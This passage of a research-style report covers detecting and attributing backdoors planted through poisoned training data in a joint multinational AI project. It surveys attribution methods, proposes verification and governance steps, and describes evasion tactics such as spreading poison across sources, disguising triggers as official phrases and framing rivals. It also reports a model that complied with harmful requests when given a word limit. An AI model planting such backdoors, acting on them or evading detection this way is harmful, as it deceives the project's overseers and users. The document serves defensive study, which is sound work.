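Smaller training pools cause other problems. A run on half the pool has half as much clean text between poisoned documents, so a backdoor may take hold there and not in the joint model. A smaller run can also miss a backdoor. Suppose member 4 has planted one that works only on Portuguese prompts, and member 6 supplies nearly all the Portuguese. A model trained on member 4's data without member 6's may learn too little Portuguese to show the behaviour, which would count in member 4's favour. Member 6 would get a positive weight, even though it did nothing wrong. Testers can reduce this risk by adding the same trusted text in all ten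 members' languages to every run.

Broad measures of skill will also vary widely when half the corpora are missing. Fitting all ten weights together removes much of this variation, because the fit attributes changes in Portuguese skill to member 6 and not to other members in the same runs.

### Why a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used datamodels to search for poisoned training images without knowing the trigger. They first argued that such a search is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack.

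As an example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels correct. A classifier trained on the result tended to answer "cat" when somebody added a hat to another picture. The poisoned photographs are plausible pictures of cats in hats, so nothing marks them as tampered with. Backdoors can also arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on the unaltered ImageNet answer "tennis ball". Earlier researchers found that antlers make a classifier more likely to answer "deer" in CIFAR-10, another image collection. A trigger is a feature that the classifier associates with a label, as it does with thousands of harmless features.

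Every defence therefore relies on an assumption. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, common ones are that poisoned images form a separate cluster in the classifier's internal activations, that the trigger is small, and that poison never helps the classifier on clean images. Attackers can violate each of these. Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data.

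They define strength by counting. Let *g*(*k*) be the average output on images with a feature when exactly *k* training images have that feature. The strength at *k* is

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

which is the effect of one more example. An effective backdoor must have a large *s*(*k*) at some point, because the classifier ignores the trigger when *k* is zero and obeys it when the training set contains all the poison. If some natural feature is stronger still, they argue, an attacker could use it as a better backdoor, so a defence would have no reason to prefer the planted one.

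The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train 100,000 classifiers on random halves of the training set.
2. Fit a datamodel for every training image, which gives a table of how much each image affects every other.
3. Search the table for a group of images that strongly support one another. An exact search is too slow, so the algorithm starts from 1,000 random groups for each candidate size and keeps swapping images in and out as long as the total improves.
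4. Score each image by how often it ends up in the final groups, discard the highest-scoring 10%, and train a new classifier on the rest.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this algorithm on eight versions of CIFAR-10 with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned. Without a defence, the classifiers got 11% to 76% of triggered images right. Classifiers trained after the algorithm removed the images it flagged got 83% to 85% right, and accuracy on clean images fell by about two or three percentage points. A rival defence called ISPL did slightly better in six of the eight versions but reached only 71% in the one with the most poison.

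One of the eight failed at first, for the same reason leave-one-out tests do. With 5% of the images poisoned, even a random half of the training set had far more poison than the backdoor needed. Adding or removing a few poisoned images changed nothing, so the measured strength was near zero. The images' estimated strength then separated poisoned from clean images only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61. Reducing the subsets to 30% of the data raised the AUROC to 0.99. This is the best experimental evidence that testers who suspect several guilty members should include each member in fewer than half of the subsets.

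### A member whose corpus is merely unusual

When the units are states, it is dangerous to assume that the strongest feature is the backdoor. In the running example, the strongest effect probably comes from an honest member, such as the one that supplies nearly all the Portuguese. Accusing the member with the largest effect would then mean accusing an honest state because its data is the most distinctive.

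Discarding clean images did little harm in Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments. When 1.5% of the images were poisoned and the algorithm discarded 10%, at least 85% of the discarded images were clean, and accuracy fell by about two or three points. Such mistakes will matter much more to a government whose contribution is discarded.

An unusual corpus can also contain natural triggers, like the tennis ball. If one state news agency supplies most of the pool's text about a border dispute and begins every story with the same dateline, the model may learn to take that government's side whenever the dateline appears, though nobody planned it. A random-subset test would correctly give the agency a large weight for this behaviour, since its data caused it. A saboteur could exploit this, as the hat example also shows. If member 4 uses its own official phrases as the trigger, it can claim that any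 odd behaviour after them is a side effect of honest text.

As with add-one-in runs, a large weight is therefore useful evidence of tampering only for narrow behaviours that honest text would hardly ever teach. For slant, the project has to decide how much influence it was willing to give a member's honest views, which no number of runs can determine.

### Scoring documents without retraining

Several methods skip the extra runs and estimate each training document's effect from one finished model. *SurrogateSHAP* warns against adding up these scores to get a member's effect, because the sum often drifts away from the true effect as the number of documents grows. The error could therefore be large for a member that contributes a billion documents.

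Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found a flaw in gradient-based influence estimators that matters especially for detecting poison. Most of these methods multiply the gradient of a training example by the gradient of the prediction under study. Once a model has learned an example well, the example's loss and gradient are small, so it gets a low score. Backdoors are easy to learn, so poison often scores low. Hammoudeh and Lowd rescale the gradients so that only their direction counts, which is why UTrace compares gradients by their cosine. They tested this on a classifier trained on 10,000 ordinary images and 150 handwritten digits from a very different source. The older methods failed to rank the digits as important for predictions about other digits, and rescaling improved a measure of ranking quality by up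 to 25 times.

The scores have also been used to find an attack's target. The model's prediction on a target depends strongly on an unusually large number of training examples, while its prediction on an ordinary input depends weakly on many. A joint project could apply this test to the inputs it logs from users, then look up which members supplied the influential documents. This would let the project search for attacks as well as trace them, but the gradients for 10 billion documents would take a lot of compute.

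*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) needs only one test image on which the model misbehaved. It computes every training image's influence on the wrong answer, then repeatedly changes the test image by blurring or rotating it and pairing it with a random label. The influence of poisoned images drops sharply after nearly every change, while that of clean images shows no consistent pattern, so the method flags images whose influence drops almost every time. Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset, compared with three for the closest competing methods.

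A method can remove poison successfully without identifying who supplied it. In one of the six, the method found all 125 poisoned images but flagged about 4,300 in total. Suppose ten owners had supplied equal shares of the images, and one of them had supplied all the poison. If the false flags fell evenly, an honest owner would have about 420 flagged images and the guilty one about 545. That difference is detectable, but false flags probably wouldn't fall evenly among states whose corpora differ in language and subject. On a larger image collection, starting from five misbehaving inputs instead of one raised the share of correct flags from 49% to 67%.

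Against *Witches' Brew*, the subtle attack that defeated both UTrace and unlearning when four of ten owners were guilty, the method found only 19% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Removing those images ended the attack completely, while removing the other 81% left it working every time. A member that planted most of the poison may therefore bear little responsibility for the behaviour, so counting poisoned documents can mislead testers about which member's data matters.

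Adding up the scores of individual examples counts near-duplicates several times. To address this, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a whole group of examples by how much more uncertain the model's answer would become without it. They estimate this increase from gradients, without retraining, and report that the method retrieved the poisoned examples in controlled backdoor attacks.

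For member-level tests, this solves one problem but brings back masking. If members 4 and 7 supply the same poison, removing member 4's copies hardly makes the answer more uncertain, so neither member gets a high score. Tailor and colleagues also use a faster score that measures how much a group would reduce uncertainty if the model trained on that group alone, as in an add-one-in run. But they choose examples one at a time, taking account of those already chosen, so once the list contains member 4's poison, member 7's copies add little and may never appear on it. Testers should therefore search the other corpora for near-copies of every document on the list. The score also has no sign, so it can't separate documents that taught a behaviour from documents that taught the model to resist it.

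### Checking the scores by retraining

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced a behaviour that nobody had planted. Goodfire, an AI research company, studied OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers published its intermediate versions. In a late stage of training, the developers showed the model pairs of answers and trained it to prefer one answer in each pair. Before this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it refused a plain request to spread lies about a competitor but complied 95% of the time when the request ended with a 50-word limit, so the limit acted much like a trigger.

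Goodfire collected 150 prompts on which the behaviour had changed and averaged the difference in the model's internal activations between complying and refusing. This average, called a *probe*, represents the behaviour as a direction in the activations. Goodfire then compared the probe with the difference between the two answers in each of 378,000 training pairs. Retraining without the 30,000 closest matches cut harmful answers by 63%. A gradient-based method and one that asked another language model to judge each pair did worse and cost at least ten times as much to run.

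The next experiment nearly tests contributors. Twenty language models had written the answers in the training pairs. Goodfire picked the four that appeared most often among the top matches and dropped every pair in which one of them had written either answer. This cut harmful answers by 84%, more than removing single pairs did. However, Goodfire tried four ways of ranking the pairs, and each produced a different set of four models. If the twenty models had been states contributing data, the choice of ranking would have determined which states were accused. A leave-one-out run for each of the twenty would have tested them directly.

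Rosser and Lee report a much less encouraging result in a 2026 Alignment Forum post. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including refusing harmful requests, leaning liberal, giving answers friendly to the Chinese government, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used probes, activations, gradients and a language-model judge to score how much each example contributed to each behaviour, then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and trained again.

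Except for refusal, this mostly worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less. The seven behaviours also emerged, some of them more weakly, when the researchers fine-tuned only on programming problems or only on reasoning problems, though refusal did not increase. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the behaviours in an earlier stage of training, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out. The experiment was small and used a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, so the results may not hold for full-scale training. But they agree with Goodfire's that removing data can change whether a model refuses harmful requests.

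Their control experiment is more directly relevant to members. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. They then removed 6,000 examples in different ways.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Bad examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
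|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradients (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Source label | 6,000 | 0.0% |

Using the source label required no scoring and removed the behaviour completely. A project that records suppliers has that label for every document, so it can test whether a member's data is responsible without finding the bad documents. The judge did equally well here, but a careful saboteur's documents would not be as easy to recognise by reading as reckless financial advice is.

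The seven behaviours also show how a member-level test could mislead. Suppose the joint model favours member 4's government, and the behaviour persists in every leave-one-out run and every random subset. Several members may have supplied enough slanted text to cause it, or the model may have learned it from trusted text that all the runs share. Testers can distinguish these cases by training a model on the trusted text alone. If that model also favours the government, no member's corpus was needed to cause the behaviour.

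## Confirming a flag before acting on it

Suppose the tests point to member 4. Acting on the result could mean discarding a tenth of the pool, retraining a joint model that costs about $76 million, or accusing a government. The testers should first try to disprove the result. They can repeat the runs with new seeds, swap member 4's text for honest text of the same kind, look for the behaviour in the joint model, and narrow the suspicion to particular documents.

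### New seeds and replacement data

The largest of 2,000 differences usually overstates the true effect, because chance helped to make it the largest. The testers should therefore confirm the flag using only new training runs. The baselines should be new too, because an unlucky baseline may have caused the flag.

The second round can use a lower threshold because it tests only one member on one measure. With three seeds and a known standard deviation σ between seeds, the threshold falls from 3.4σ to 1.6σ. An honest member that the first round flagged by chance has a 1 in 40 chance of crossing this threshold in the same direction. That is too high for a serious decision, so the testers should use more seeds and a stricter threshold. Training design C's two models (trusted text with and without member 4's corpus) with ten new seeds takes about 1.2% of the joint run's compute. The equivalent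 in design B takes 19%.

Testers can use replacement data to check whether honest content explains the difference. An ideal control would differ from the suspect data only in the poison. *ToxScreen* (2026), which studies how to detect poisoned language models, has such controls because its researchers made the poison themselves. For every setup, they also trained a matched model on the same mixture without the poisoned examples. Testers who have just flagged member 4 don't know which documents to remove, so they have to bring in text from elsewhere. If the corpus contains newspapers or court records, archived copies from before the project began would be the closest match. If the archived copies prove harmless and the delivered ones don't, the testers can compare the two versions and read whatever differs.

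### Reproducing the behaviour in the joint model

A traceback starts from a report of the behaviour in the joint model, but the report may be false. Rose and colleagues assume that clients report errors honestly, and warn that a malicious client could submit made-up events to incriminate a data owner. The project should rerun the reported prompt on the deployed version of the model before starting a traceback.

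In a search, the testers run the prompts that separated the small models on the joint model. If the prompts trigger nothing unusual, the testers should also try the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, because fine-tuning may have weakened a backdoor. If the search takes place before the joint run, there is no joint model to test, and the project must decide on evidence from the small models alone. That is a good reason to prefer responses it can reverse.

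Retraining the joint model without member 4's data would be the decisive experiment, but *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) calls this sort of check "computationally prohibitive" for large models. The testers therefore have to combine two weaker findings: the small models show the behaviour only when trained on member 4's data, and the joint model shows it too. Even together, these findings don't rule out that the joint model might have learned the behaviour from something else in the pool.

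Access could also be an obstacle. In Forethought's proposal, the founding members each hold part of the encrypted joint model, and two thirds of them must agree before anyone can decrypt it. Running prompts needs only ordinary access, but inspecting the model's internals or fine-tuning a copy might need a vote, unless the members authorise such tests in advance.

### Narrowing the search within the corpus

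The testers now want to find 500 poisoned documents among a billion. Repeatedly halving the corpus would not work, because getting down to 1,000 documents would take 20 rounds and the signal disappears after one or two. In each round, the testers would split the corpus into random halves, train a model on each, and keep the half that produces the backdoor. The table assumes, as before, that the backdoor's success rate rises steadily from 0% at 100 poisoned documents to 100% at 250.

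| Part of member 4's corpus | Documents | Poisoned documents | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 billion | 500 | 100% |
| A random half | 500 million | about 250 | nearly 100% |
| A random quarter | 250 million | about 125 | about 17% |
| A random eighth | 125 million | about 62 | 0% |
| The one source that contains the poison | 20 million | 500 | 100% |
| One monthly batch from that source | 500,000 | 500 | 100% |

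Leaving out a random half doesn't help either, because the 250 poisoned documents in the other half keep the backdoor alive.

The last two rows show why it is better to split the corpus by source or date. Both rows assume that member 4's corpus comes from 50 sources of equal size, each delivered in 40 monthly batches, and that all the poison arrived in one batch. The testers train a model on the trusted text, save a checkpoint, and continue 50 copies of it, each on a different source. With three seeds, this takes about 0.3% of the joint run's compute. The testers then repeat this with the 40 batches from the poisoned source. At one document per second, one person could read the identified batch in six days.

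Lin and colleagues tested a similar design on a classifier of Amazon reviews. They sorted 300,000 users into 300 groups by time and planted 5 poisons in one group and 10 in another. They trained each model on a random set of users from a random set of groups, so the same models could identify both guilty groups and guilty users. A small number of models was enough to find the groups. With about 1,500 models, the method found 60% of the guilty users with almost no false accusations, whereas a version that ignored the groups found none.

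A careful member can defeat this by spreading its poison evenly. With 10 poisoned documents in each of 50 sources, no single source creates the backdoor, and removing one leaves 490 poisoned documents. The member also supplies the source labels and dates, so it can choose them to its advantage. The testers should therefore try groupings that the member doesn't control, such as web addresses or similarity of content. They could also train several times on each random part to repeat the poisoned documents it contains, but it is unclear whether four passes over 125 poisoned documents have the same effect as one pass over 500 different ones.

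Scoring every document with gradients avoids splitting the corpus, but it may work less well on national corpora than on mixed data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* reports that two such methods, Poison Forensics and the one by Hammoudeh and Lowd, performed worse when the training data was unbalanced. The testers can try any method on a known case first. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* does this by fine-tuning models on invented facts, which the models could have learned only from known documents. The testers could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of member 4's corpus and see whether their procedure finds it.

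Once they have a list of suspect documents, they can run the kind of control that *ToxScreen* uses and train a model on trusted text and member 4's corpus without those documents. The model should behave normally and still know member 4's language. That result would be much stronger evidence against an honest explanation than the result of a run with replacement data, because nearly all the honest content stays in place.

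### Tying documents to their supplier

An accused government may say that the documents aren't its own. Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018), in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, describe an early system that anticipates this. CalTrain lets several parties train an image classifier without showing one another their images. The contributors encrypt their images, and the server decrypts them only inside a protected area of its processor. After training, it runs every image through the finished model and records four things:

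- a *fingerprint*, which is the list of activations in the network's second-to-last layer
- the image's label
- the contributor who supplied it
- a *hash*, a short code computed from the file that changes if anybody alters the file

When the model misclassifies an image, investigators compute that image's fingerprint and look for the closest fingerprints among training images with the same label. They ask the contributors for the original images and check each one against its hash, so that nobody can substitute a clean one.

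Gu and colleagues tried this on a face-recognition model with a backdoor that made it identify any face carrying a certain stamp as the actor A.J. Buckley. For a stamped photograph of the director Ridley Scott, the nine closest training images were all poisoned. For one of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, three of the nine were unaltered pictures of women that the original dataset had mislabelled as Buckley. A manual check found that only 49.7% of the 1,000 images under his name showed him, while 24.3% were mislabelled and the links to the rest were dead.

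They tested only image models. Pretraining has no class labels to narrow the search, and a single fingerprint for 1,000 tokens might obscure a three-token trigger. The record of sources and hashes transfers more easily. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines the hashes of all documents in a tree, where each hash covers the two below it, so the hash at the top (the *root*) represents the whole dataset. Each entry also covers the document's source and processing. Proving that one document belongs to a corpus of a billion documents takes about 30 hashes. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), every stage of the data pipeline signs its output before the next stage uses it, and the root can go into a public log that nobody can rewrite.

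A joint project could ask each member to sign the root hash of its corpus on delivery. If a poisoned document is covered by member 4's signed root, it arrived with member 4's delivery. If no member's root covers it, somebody added it later. The signature also protects member 4 from being framed. But *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a small change in wording produces a very different hash, so the project must record hashes before and after it cleans the text. Otherwise, it won't be able to trace cleaned documents to the signed roots.

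Hashes don't show that the testers trained the models as they claim. The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, for example, protects the records but doesn't prove that the training behind them was correct. Member 4 could allege that somebody added poisoned data to its add-one-in run. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address this with a signed record of every training step, including hashes of the data and of a compressed sketch of the model's parameters. The system replays a random sample of steps to check that they lead to the recorded result. An outsider can then check whether particular data was included in or excluded from a run. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long. The fast version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with an obfuscated program running beside the training code, which is a strong assumption if the trainer is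 a state.

### Cause and intent

If all these checks succeed, the project knows that certain documents in member 4's delivery cause a behaviour in small models, and that the joint model behaves the same way. Training runs can't show whether member 4's government intended this, because a document has the same effect on a model whoever wrote it. Gu and colleagues allow for contributors that are malicious, careless or hacked, and Rose and colleagues speak of "compromised" data owners.

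| Explanation | What investigators might find |
|---|---|
| An outsider poisoned web pages that member 4 crawled | The poison is only in crawled text, and independent web archives or other members' crawls contain the same pages |
| Somebody compromised a contractor that prepared the corpus | The poison is only in that contractor's batches, or member 4's own copies of the files are clean |
| Somebody inside the project added the documents | The documents don't fit the root that member 4 signed |
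| Nobody intended the behaviour | The documents make sense as ordinary text and share no unexplained string |
| Member 4's government planted the poison | The poison runs through sources that only the government controls, and officials' records or witnesses support this |

The backdoor's purpose is weak evidence of who planted it. To discredit member 4, a rival that had infiltrated one of its contractors could plant a backdoor that makes the model loyal to member 4.

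Accidents can also look like sabotage. The trigger-like behaviour that Goodfire traced in OLMo 2 was accidental. The model's developers had GPT-4o score the candidate answers for the training pairs, and in some pairs the winning answer complied with a harmful request, so training reinforced it. If a joint project filters or scores its members' data, a fault in that process could likewise make an innocent member look guilty.

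### Decisions to make in advance

In Syria, the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, has one body to determine whether anyone used toxic chemicals as weapons and another to identify the perpetrators. The first, the Fact-Finding Mission, has no mandate to say who was responsible. The second, the Investigation and Identification Team, spent two years testing several scenarios against the evidence for its third report before it named the Syrian air force. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds" (OPCW, 2023). The team left the response to the international community.

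The mission began in 2014, but member states created the identification team only in 2018, when attacks had already happened. According to Al-Bab's blog post *Political pressures expected as new team starts investigating chemical attacks in Syria* (2019), Russia and a few other countries opposed the team and then tried to delay it, while Syria refused to recognise it. Members of a joint AI project would find it easier to agree on an attribution body before anyone is accused. None of these sources discusses tampered training data, so applying them to a joint AI project, here and below, is an inference.

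The company that trains the joint model shouldn't be the only one to test it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a similar separation for a US government project, between the team that monitors risks and the people who manage them. When the OPCW sends samples away for analysis, they go to at least two independent laboratories (OPCW, *Sampling and Analysis LAB*). A joint project could have two teams in different countries train their own models from the same signed data.

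**Who may see the data and results.** CalTrain's investigators ask only for the suspicious originals, which keeps the rest of a contributor's data private. Testers of a joint model need whole corpora, but the other members may need only the scores. The trigger needs more secrecy, since anyone who learns it can use the backdoor until the project repairs the model. Staff may also discover something that embarrasses their own government. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel in which a surrogate represents an anonymous dissenting employee.

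**An accused member can repeat some of the runs.** Chemical weapons inspectors divide a sample into eight parts and give one to the inspected state. Similarly, a joint project could give member 4 the code, the seeds and the trusted text so that it can repeat the add-one-in runs on its own corpus. It couldn't repeat design B's runs without the other nine members' data, so design C is the better basis for an accusation. The testers should write new prompts afterwards, because member 4 will have learned how the test works.

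**Which response fits which evidence.** Hastings-Woodhouse wants the threshold for reporting a dangerous capability to sit well below the threshold for a pause. The same principle suggests a scale like this one:

| Evidence | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | Repeat the runs, and hold the corpus back from any training run about to start | The testers, without a vote |
| The effect survives new seeds and replacement data | Exclude the corpus from the next training run and inspect it | The testers, who inform every member |
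| The testers find the documents, and removing them removes the behaviour | Discard those documents, keep the rest under closer inspection, and ask member 4 where they came from | The technical board |
| The joint model shows the behaviour too | Suspend the model, then repair or retrain it | The technical board |
| A separate investigation finds who planted the documents | Accuse, and impose penalties | The members, without the accused |

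Repair takes much less compute than retraining when the testers know the trigger, since 100 counterexamples greatly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors. But repairing one backdoor doesn't rule out that the same member planted another trigger that nobody has found.

The voting rules matter most in the last row. Under Forethought's draft treaty, votes are proportional to equity, and the United States holds 52%. Enforcement is a major decision that needs two thirds of the vote, so the United States could block any action against itself, while a small member could not. Excluding the accused member from the vote would remove this veto, but Forethought designed the US majority to make the project acceptable to the United States, which might refuse to join without it.
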